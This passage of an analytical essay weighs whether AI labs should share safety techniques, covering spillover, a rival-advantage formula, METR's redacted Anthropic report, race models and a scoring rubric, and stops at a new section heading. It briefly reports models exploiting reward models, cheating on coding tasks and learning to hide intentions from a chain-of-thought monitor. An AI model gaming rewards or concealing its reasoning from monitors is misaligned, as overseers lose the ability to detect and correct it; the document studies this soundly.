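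The two sides came closer to agreeing when they compared numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would do more harm than average investment because more of it would go directly into building human-level AI.

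These estimates are rough. They measure the effect on the whole field, which also depends on who adopts a technique and what they would have done without it, so RLHF could have a large spillover and still have brought progress forward by only a few weeks.

### Process supervision

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer and so can reward bad reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and leaves a model less room to exploit a flawed measure of success.

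"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested process supervision at OpenAI on competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one of them. To train the process-supervised reward model, people labelled about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. This model scored a solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying the estimates, so one doubtful step lowered the score of the whole solution. For example, a solution with steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 would score only 0.38.

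The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the method among ways to make models more capable and reports an improvement of about 8 per cent over outcome supervision. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, process supervision scored 72.9 per cent, outcome supervision scored 63.8 per cent, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3 per cent.

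The two large reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They kept the solutions the same and changed only the form of supervision. The large reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data they tested. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found no such advantage in final accuracy on easier, primary-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller amount of process supervision in that study.

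Lightman and colleagues call the result a "negative alignment tax" and hope it will lead more developers to adopt the method. But they measured only the improvement in mathematics. Their reward model chose among finished solutions, and they deliberately didn't use it to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show whether process supervision makes a model safer to train. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, they argued for a gain in safety (Δ*S*) after measuring only the change in capabilities (Δ*C*). Ren and colleagues later complained that researchers increasingly applied the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising models that outperform their supervisors, to work on process feedback and better mathematics scores.

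Later developers tried to use process supervision in training, with less success. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek explains why it abandoned the method for its reasoning model:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Models may do this poorly, and people are too expensive to use on a large scale.
- The model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes extra computation.

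DeepSeek instead relied mainly on rewards for correct final answers. Its model scored 97.3 per cent on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, without choosing from a large set of solutions. The two scores don't fairly compare the methods, because DeepSeek's model was newer and had learned to reason at length. DeepSeek also agreed that process supervision is good at ranking finished solutions, which is what OpenAI had tested. But its result showed that developers could reach the top of this benchmark without process supervision.

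Other work suggests that the advantage was narrower than it first appeared. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from individual steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem would still need a hundred times as much data. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of process reward on models of three sizes, and none of them worked. Even when a reward seemed plausible, it suited only one kind of problem, such as linear algebra.

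The safety argument for process supervision, that it should make models less likely to exploit their reward, has also run into difficulty. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a reward model that had learned from OpenAI's published step labels learned to produce empty or nonsensical answers that still received high scores. This failure disappeared when the researchers replaced the original labels with ones from a reward model trained without human labels, but that reward model could also be exploited later in training.

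Process supervision had a spillover in 2023 because it improved the choice among mathematical solutions, but competitors soon got better results in other ways. By early 2025, keeping the method secret would have done little to protect a lab's lead in mathematics. Measurements of spillover should therefore include the date and the alternative methods available at the time.

### Techniques with little spillover, or with a cost

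Some safety techniques measure a model without changing it, so they have no direct effect on the answers customers see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes one. Its published prompt lets any capable model score another model's written reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Developers can use the scores to check whether a change in training has made the reasoning harder to monitor.

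A monitor can have spillover, however, if developers use its judgements as a training reward. OpenAI researchers tried this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the model kept cheating and learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating. The researchers conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up the improvement they could get from training directly on the reasoning. The same monitor can therefore have positive, negative or no spillover, depending on how a lab uses it.

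OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines another form of this tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one while being easier to monitor, but the developer has to use more computation and the customer waits longer for an answer of similar quality.

Constitutional classifiers have a more direct downside, because they add computation and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's 2026 redesign reduced both problems, but even an efficient filter doesn't help a customer write an essay or fix code, so its spillover is zero or slightly negative.

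The evidence for the eight test cases differs greatly in quality, and almost none of it comes from the full controlled comparison described above.

| Technique | Effect on usefulness | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated auditing tools | None directly | The tools test a finished model and leave it unchanged |
| Sparse autoencoders | None directly | They are used to inspect a model |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | None, or a cost; positive if used lightly in training | OpenAI's training experiments |
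| Constitutional classifiers | Slightly negative | Measured computing costs and refusals |
| Deliberative alignment | Mixed | OpenAI's models refused fewer harmless requests, but an open version refused many more |
| Inoculation prompting | Probably close to none | In Anthropic's experiment, the model misbehaved less in other settings but still cheated on its coding tasks |
| RLHF | Strongly positive, with some losses | InstructGPT's results with contractors and on public tests |
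| Process supervision | Positive in 2023, less clear now | OpenAI's mathematics experiments and later attempts to use it in training |

A safety technique that doesn't directly improve a product can still do so indirectly. If an audit reveals that a model flatters its users, the developer may fix the problem and improve the product. The improvement comes from the fix, which may be a separate technique with its own spillover, but a competitor without a good audit might never have found the problem.

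### Whether useful safety work can ever be separate

Some people think it is pointless to look for safety techniques without spillover, because any technique worth having will improve the product. Ren and colleagues set out part of this argument in their discussion of alignment, and Thurnherr's point that safer systems are also more reliable supports it. In full, it has three premises:

1. A safety technique is useful only if it makes a model behave more as people want.
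2. People want competent models, so a model that behaves more as they want is a better product.
3. A technique that makes a better product gives a substantial capability benefit to anyone who receives it.

If all three were true, no useful safety technique would be separable from capability.

The first premise treats "people" as a single group. Someone who asks for instructions to make a nerve agent gets less of what they want when a classifier blocks the request. The block benefits people who might have been poisoned, most of whom may never have used the model. If "people" means people in general, the premise is true but no longer supports the second premise, which is about what customers want from a product.

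The second premise is strongest for methods such as RLHF. People usually prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so training on their preferences rewards competence. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this, and recommend that safety researchers avoid such broad preferences and train models on more lasting human values. For example, a researcher could use pairs of equally accurate answers that differ only in whether the model admits its uncertainty. The premise can fail because people sometimes like behaviour that is bad for them, so a model that stops flattering its users may be safer but less popular.

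The third premise leaves out the size of the effect. A technique that improves a model by a tenth of a percentage point and one that makes people prefer it 73 per cent of the time both have some spillover, but only the second gives a lab much reason for secrecy. Christiano expects safety research as a whole to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, because relatively few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up progress.

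A defender of the argument could reply that even a filter has commercial value, because it lets a company sell a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous to release. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar worry, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. This effect may be large, but it isn't spillover, because it affects whether a company sells a product rather than how good the product is. It also depends on the company, since a developer that would have released the model anyway gains nothing from the filter and pays more for computing.

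The argument is therefore roughly right about training methods that reward whatever people prefer, but wrong about filters and many inspection tools. For methods in between, such as deliberative alignment, the effect on product quality depends on details like the choice of training prompts, so a lab can learn it only by measuring. Before withholding such a method on the grounds that it would improve a competitor's product, a lab should compare versions of its own model with and without the method.

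## How much a shared technique helps rivals

A lab can't learn what a competitor would gain from a safety technique just by testing the technique on its own model, because the competitor may already use it, may be unable to use it, or may be about to discover it. For one competitor, a lab can estimate rival advantage as

rival advantage = *G* × *L* × *U* × *T*

*G* is the competitor's monthly gain from using the technique. *L* is the probability that the competitor lacks the technique now, and *U* is the probability that a competitor without the technique could use it. *T* is the number of months the competitor would have needed to find the technique alone. The total is the sum of the results for all competitors. Askell and colleagues and Bucknall and colleagues also considered what a rival would gain from cooperation, but they left the size of that gain to judgement.

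### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab with one competitor is thinking about publishing two techniques. One trains a model on people's preferences, which makes it much more pleasant to use. The other is a cheaper filter design, which lowers the cost of running the model but doesn't improve its answers. The table uses invented figures.

| | Training method | Filter design |
|---|---|---|
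| Monthly gain if the competitor uses it (*G*) | $10 million | $1 million |
| Chance that the competitor lacks it (*L*) | 5% | 80% |
| Chance that it could then use it (*U*) | 90% | 75% |
| Months to find it alone (*T*) | 2 | 12 |
| Rival advantage | $0.9 million | $7.2 million |

The training method is worth ten times as much per month as the filter to a company that uses it. But publishing the filter design would help the competitor eight times as much as publishing the training method, because the competitor almost certainly has the training method already and would probably have spent a year without the filter.

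Sharing RLHF helped rivals a lot in 2022, but every established lab now knows the idea, so another paper explaining it would give them almost nothing. Sharing a lab's trained reward model would help them more, because they don't have it. The lab therefore needs a separate estimate for each part of a technique, such as the idea and the trained model.

*U* has to describe only competitors that lack the technique. Suppose five out of ten competitors lack it and five have the skill to use it. If the five skilled companies are the ones that already have the technique, no competitor would benefit from sharing it, even though multiplying the two shares suggests that a quarter would.

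*T*, the time competitors would need to work out a technique themselves, may shrink a lot as soon as a lab announces a result. A competitor that knows a method works will search harder for it and won't give up after a few failures. A lab that publishes the idea but withholds the recipe should therefore estimate how long competitors would need to work out the recipe once they know the idea.

### Who can use a technique and who can profit from it

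*U* varies between companies largely because of what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal (*Absorptive Capacity*, 1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on the related knowledge a firm already has, and that firms build it partly as a by-product of their own research. A company that has run reinforcement learning for years can read about a new kind of reward and quickly judge whether to try it, while one that has only fine-tuned models on examples would first have to learn how to keep a reinforcement learning run stable.

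The same experience makes a competitor more likely to have the technique already. These probabilities are also invented:

| Competitor | Lacks the technique | Could use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Lab a year behind | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Startup that has never trained a large model | 95% | 5% | 4.8% |

In this example, the developer a year behind is the most likely to benefit from the shared technique, so a lab that worries mainly about its closest competitor may be focusing on the wrong company.

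Sharing is also most likely to improve safety at that developer, because a technique can make a developer safer only if the developer lacks it and can use it. *L* and *U* therefore raise both the safety benefit of sharing and the rival's advantage, as does *T*. If a technique gives rivals little advantage because everyone has it or nobody else can run it, sharing it is harmless but does little for safety. The best techniques to share do little for a competitor's business (low *G*) and are new to other developers and easy for them to use.

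*G* also varies between companies. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) argued that inventors often earn less than their imitators because an invention usually needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and after-sales service, before it makes much money. The British company EMI, for example, invented the CT scanner but lost its lead within a few years to American companies that already knew how to sell and service medical equipment.

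For AI companies, complementary assets include chips, customers and a popular app. A company with a billion users may earn more than the inventor from a method that makes answers slightly more pleasant, and it can collect more feedback to improve the method further. A university group might reproduce the method and earn nothing from it. A lab therefore loses little revenue by sharing the method privately with universities, but publishing it would also make it available to the company with a billion users.

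### What a description gives away

Sharing a safety technique can also help competitors who don't adopt it, because the paper can reveal information about the lab's other work. A paper on a filter for chemistry questions might include a breakdown of the lab's training data, showing that the lab has tripled the share of chemistry. A paper about stopping a model from cheating has to describe the tasks the model cheated on and how the lab scored them, which reveals part of the reward design. If a lab publishes a method for monitoring teams of a thousand agents, competitors can guess what it plans to sell next year.

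A lab can apply the same formula to each fact a description reveals, with *G* as the monthly value of knowing that fact. To find facts it can safely remove, the lab can delete each detail in turn and ask whether an outsider could still use the technique and check that it works. An outsider could usually do both without a breakdown of the whole training set, so the lab can leave that out.

This remedy doesn't work when the sensitive detail is the evidence for a claim. The clearest example so far is a dispute over the pace of Anthropic's research.

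### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's research speed

METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

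Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed METR. The list includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, how much computation Anthropic used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. A competitor planning its own training would want most of this information.

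Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the removed material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A competitor doing similar research would probably lack Anthropic's analysis and could immediately use it to decide which obstacles to spend money on. Anthropic's stated reason is therefore plausible for this item. But readers also need the analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue, so no edit could have kept it from competitors while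 still giving readers that evidence.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows roughly what is missing, but not whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have read the same data differently.

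Some differences between public and private accounts are harder to explain as attempts to avoid helping rivals. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was above or below 2 would hardly help a competitor train a better model.

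The uncertainty mattered for judging risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

How much a lab redacts may depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also left the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues unredacted. On automated research, by contrast, Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evaluations, internal monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated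 R&D" section*.

One explanation is that evidence of misbehaviour shows a competitor little about building a better model, while evidence of research speed consists largely of training records. But access differed too. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, so they had less to reveal than METR did after its deeper investigation in the autumn.

METR's finding also affects estimates of how much other techniques would help rivals. If competitors are speeding up as Anthropic is, a technique that once would have taken them a year to find might now take six months. That would halve *T*, although each month of lead may be worth more when the whole field is moving faster.

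### Showing the evidence to a few people

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". To let outsiders see what it can't publish, the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It expects evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

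Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why private auditing may not be enough. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and wrote several weeks before the report on Anthropic appeared. An auditor can verify a standardised claim in private, but Cotra argues that AI companies don't yet make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. If a few experts judge the risk using evidence that nobody else can see, other researchers can't test their reasoning or turn it into a standard.

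In November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, also asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify leaving material out of a publication but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

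The formula supports Byrne's position on this point. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so giving it a confidential copy helps competitors only if the copy leaks. If the chance of a leak were 5 per cent, the expected advantage to competitors would be a twentieth of the advantage from publication. Anthropic may think a leak is more likely, but White gave the committee the same reason for withholding the material that Anthropic had given for redacting it from the public report.

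### Legal grounds for redaction

Anthropic's right to redact METR's report came from the terms of the assessment. Where a law or code requires a lab to publish something itself, the rules also define what the lab may leave out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from the same year, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

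| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with other laws | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| What readers learn about a redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the grounds for it allow | The code requires no explanation |
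| The full version | The developer must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office receives it |

Neither text lists the acceleration of other developers as a ground for redaction. In California, Anthropic's reason would fit best under trade secrets, which are broadly facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that their owner tries to keep secret. A lab would therefore need a plausible case that disclosure would help its rivals. It might also cite public safety, arguing that faster competitors make the world more dangerous. That reading would let a lab redact almost anything that could help someone build a better model, including facts competitors already know.

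The EU's phrase "sensitive commercial information" is broader than "trade secrets", so a company may be able to remove more from the public version. But the regulator can still check the evidence, so broad redaction weakens oversight less. In California, readers get more explanation of the redactions, much like METR's table of missing evidence, but the state doesn't automatically get the complete document.

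Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to outside audits or evaluations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't require them to publish the results.

### What helping rivals costs the lab that shares

Helping a competitor may hurt the sharing lab less than it seems. If an accident at one lab could ruin all of them, each has a selfish reason to make the others safer. Gan's economic model can be used to compare the benefit of safer rivals with the commercial loss.

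In the model, three labs compete to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. An earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, with each month of head start multiplying its odds against a competitor by about 1.08. A lab's payoff is

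(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (*B* + 3*B* × chance of winning)

Gan doesn't apply this to a shared technique, but suppose one lab publishes something that puts both its competitors a month ahead of where they would have been. That lab's chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, so the last bracket falls from 2*B* to 1.95*B*, a loss of 2.5 per cent.

The competitors' extra speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, because safety research has less time to catch up. On Gan's figures, this lowers the chance of avoiding one by about 5 per cent, from 25 per cent to about 24 per cent. The lab's payoff therefore falls by almost 8 per cent in total. To break even, the lab would need the technique to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 per cent to about 27 per cent, before counting the effect of the extra speed.

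More than two-thirds of the loss in this example comes from the added danger. Sharing a safety technique that doesn't speed up competitors causes none of that loss, so the lab gains from sharing it even if it improves safety only slightly.

These results depend on assuming that a catastrophe is likely and would ruin every lab. The 75 per cent risk comes from an illustrative scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the labs faced no common danger, helping competitors would bring only a commercial loss. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes how much they invest in research after the technique becomes public.

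### Whether rivals respond by taking more risk

Competitors may well respond to a shared safety technique by speeding up, because a lab that feels safer has less reason to hold back. Gan tests this in a model of three labs by making safety research more productive at all of them, which is the closest the model comes to sharing a technique. A 25 per cent improvement lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs keep their old speed. But they respond by raising the share of their computing that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

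Sharing still reduces the danger in this case, but how much depends on how strongly fear of a catastrophe was restraining the labs. A lab that ignored the danger wouldn't speed up when the danger fell, so the full benefit would remain.

The response can also be larger than the benefit. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *s*, where a firm's top speed is 1. While either firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race regardless or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold.

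In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is *h* whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and *b* the rate at which they shrink with its competitor's. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing alone. Pacing is an equilibrium when

*h* ≥ (1 − *s*) × (*a* − *b*)

and racing is an equilibrium when

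*h* ≤ (1 − *s*) × *a*

Fudenberg and Koh don't model sharing, and they treat safety progress as outside both firms' control. But a shared technique could change either *h* or *s*, with opposite effects. In an invented example where *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If *h* is 0.6, racing and pacing are both possible, so two cautious firms can stay at the threshold and avoid the risk entirely.

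Suppose they share a technique that makes being above the threshold a third less dangerous, so *h* falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms race into a danger they could previously have avoided. If the technique instead speeds up safety research and raises *s* to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5. With *h* still at 0.6, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

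A filter that limits the damage a badly behaved model can do is more like the change in *h*, while an auditing tool that helps researchers find and fix faults sooner is more like the change in *s*. Most techniques probably have both effects, and nobody has measured either well enough to put numbers into these formulas.

### Full openness and visible progress

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. This gives competitors as much help as possible, but in the model it slows the race. The reason lies in how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a racing lab accepts it. The required fall in cumulative risk is

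*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ of 0.075 and π of a half, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint value, a month's delay would have to reduce the risk by only 0.25 per cent.

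Full openness removes the second term because all the labs arrive together, so none can win the prize by hurrying. It also reduces the first term to *r*. Each lab's research now moves every lab forward, so each lab considers all the danger its work creates, rather than only a third of the industry-wide effect. The labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months instead of the 18 they would take if racing, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

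This result holds only if every lab publishes everything at once. Gan notes that real releases come late, which restores a head start, and that labs keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can use published findings too. A lab that published alone would not benefit in this way, because its competitors could use its findings and keep their own private. The result also concerns findings about capability, so it gives little support for sharing a single safety technique, since doing so does not change the competition for the prize.

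Fudenberg and Koh study a more limited kind of openness, in which firms see how advanced each other's internal models are. If they see this only after a delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its competitor responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing therefore works only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

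*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reached the opposite conclusion with an older model, finding that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The results differ largely because each team in the older model chooses its level of safety once, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can start racing when it sees a competitor break away. The prospect of that response discourages the competitor from trying.

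To respond with restraint, a firm needs to know how far its competitors have got, but not how they trained their models. METR's report provides roughly this information, since it estimates Anthropic's pace with most of the training details removed. A lab can therefore withhold much of what would help its competitors and still give them a reason for restraint, provided they believe the estimate without seeing the best evidence for it.

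## Combining the criteria into a judgement

No published framework covers all six criteria, so the rubric below is a new proposal. It scores a technique from 0 to 3 on each criterion. A higher score always favours sharing, so a technique that scores 3 on weights hardly depends on the lab's weights.

### The rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' safety policies from A to F on seven criteria. It uses the same general description of each grade for every criterion, and warns that raters might struggle to tell six grades apart. Four levels, each with its own description (an "anchor") for each criterion, should be easier to apply.

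| Criterion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Works through a public API | Needs a model the user can inspect or retrain, but an open-weight one does nearly as well | Works much less well on open-weight models | Works only on the lab's own model |
| Private data | Public data lose under 10% of the benefit | Public data lose 10–33% | Public data lose more than a third | No usable substitute exists |
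| Scale | Costs under $10,000 | Costs under $100,000 | Costs under $10 million | Costs more, or works only on the largest models |
| Infrastructure | Ordinary software is enough | Outsiders can build an equivalent | Outsiders can build only a rough imitation | Needs the lab's own systems |
| Spillover | Customers gain nothing, or lose something | A small gain that few customers notice | A clear gain on some tasks | A gain that most customers notice |
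| Rival advantage | Competitors gain almost nothing | Competitors save some work, but their products hardly change | Competitors' products become noticeably better or cheaper for some months | Competitors gain a major advantage for a year or more |

Before scoring, a rater has to decide who would receive the technique. The scores below assume a university group or small developer with API accounts and open-weight models. A regulator who wanted to inspect a lab's closed model would give sparse autoencoders 0 on the weights criterion, because the autoencoders need activations that only the lab can provide.

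The scores describe each technique in the year shown, when a lab was deciding what to do with it. Publishing a technique gives it to every competitor, so its rival advantage soon drops to almost nothing. If raters used today's values, the rubric would "predict" that labs share whatever they have already shared.

### Scores for the eight techniques

| Technique | Weights | Data | Scale | Infrastructure | Spillover | Rivals | Reasons for disputable scores |
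|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated auditing tools (2025) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Data: private system prompts make tests more realistic. Rivals: they save the work of building a similar tool. |
| Sparse autoencoders (2024) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Scale: a full set covers every layer of a model. Rivals: the method had little commercial use. |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (2025) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Weights: open-weight models show their raw reasoning, but closed ones often give only a summary. |
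| Constitutional classifiers (2025) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Data: outsiders lack Anthropic's unrestricted model but can generate examples with others. Scale: testing cost Anthropic $95,000 in rewards. |
| Deliberative alignment (2024) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Weights: DeepSeek-R1, which outsiders later used, wasn't out yet. Infrastructure: the method includes reinforcement learning with a private scoring model. |
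| Inoculation prompting (2025) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Rivals: they can keep using flawed training tasks with less risk. |
| RLHF (2022) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Data: 40 contractors supplied examples and rankings. Rivals: the idea was public, but few had made it work for a general assistant. |
| Process supervision (2023) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Data: people labelled 800,000 steps. Scale: GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. |

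The data percentages come from the substitution test, which hardly anyone has run, so most of the data scores are estimates. Deliberative alignment is an exception. Wang and colleagues' open version lost at most 12 to 15 per cent of the benefit on harmful requests, which gives it a data score of 2.

Constitutional classifiers are the hardest case to score for data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes what its developer, Astroware, calls the first open-weight version of these classifiers. Astroware wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, used models to generate most of the roughly 1.26 million training examples, and trained small Qwen models on them. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. This shows that outsiders can follow the method without Anthropic's data. But HaloGuard checks only requests,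 whereas Anthropic's system also checks answers, and Astroware compared HaloGuard with other open filters but not with Anthropic's. For these reasons, a strict rater could reasonably give constitutional classifiers a 1 for data.

The evidence is better for inoculation prompting. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with a prompt requesting Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English and often in capitals, though it had learned the capitals less well than it otherwise would. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such loss, so switching to an open-weight model didn't weaken the technique in this test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never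 when it didn't.

Sparse autoencoders score low for scale because a full set takes so much computation and storage. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) project trained more than 400 of them, using over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. A university could still train one autoencoder for one layer of a small model, and for that purpose it would score the method higher.

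### Why a single total is misleading

Adding up the six scores would treat very different techniques alike. For example, a deception detector fitted to a lab's own model would score 0, 2, 3 and 1 on the four kinds of dependence, and 3 on both spillover and rival advantage. The instruction to "think step by step" would have scored 3 on every kind of dependence when it was new, and 0 on both spillover and rival advantage. Both total 12, even though only the lab can use the detector and anyone, including every competitor, can use the instruction.

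The two halves of the rubric conflict because the chance that a competitor could use a technique (*U*) is one of the factors in rival advantage. A lab that releases its private data to make a method easier to use raises *U* for competitors as well as for universities.

The conflict is weaker than it looks. A high *U* does a lab little harm if the technique has little commercial value. And dependence often excludes universities and regulators but not leading competitors, which have their own frontier models, data and training systems.

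It is therefore better to report two scores:

- "Usable elsewhere" is the lowest of the four dependence scores.
- "Cheap to give away" is the score for rival advantage.

Spillover isn't part of the second score because rival advantage already includes it, through the competitor's monthly gain (*G*). Counting it again would distort the result for RLHF, whose spillover score today would still be 0 even though another paper about it would no longer help established rivals. Spillover is still worth scoring because a lab can measure it directly and use it to check its estimate of rival advantage.

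With 2 as the pass mark for both scores, the techniques fall into these groups:

| | Cheap to give away | Costly to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Usable elsewhere | Automated auditing tools, chain-of-thought monitoring, constitutional classifiers, inoculation prompting | None |
| Hard to use elsewhere | Sparse autoencoders, deliberative alignment | RLHF, process supervision |

A technique is easy to judge when outsiders can use it and sharing it does the lab little harm. Sharing sparse autoencoders or deliberative alignment also does little harm, but most outsiders need something more from the lab, such as trained autoencoders or access to a model. RLHF and process supervision were the least attractive to share, because well-funded competitors could use them and most universities couldn't.

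None of the eight techniques as a whole is both usable by others and commercially damaging to share, but parts of some are. For example, a closed model's raw reasoning is useful to anyone who can fine-tune a model, and competitors could use it for distillation.

### Three ways to combine the scores

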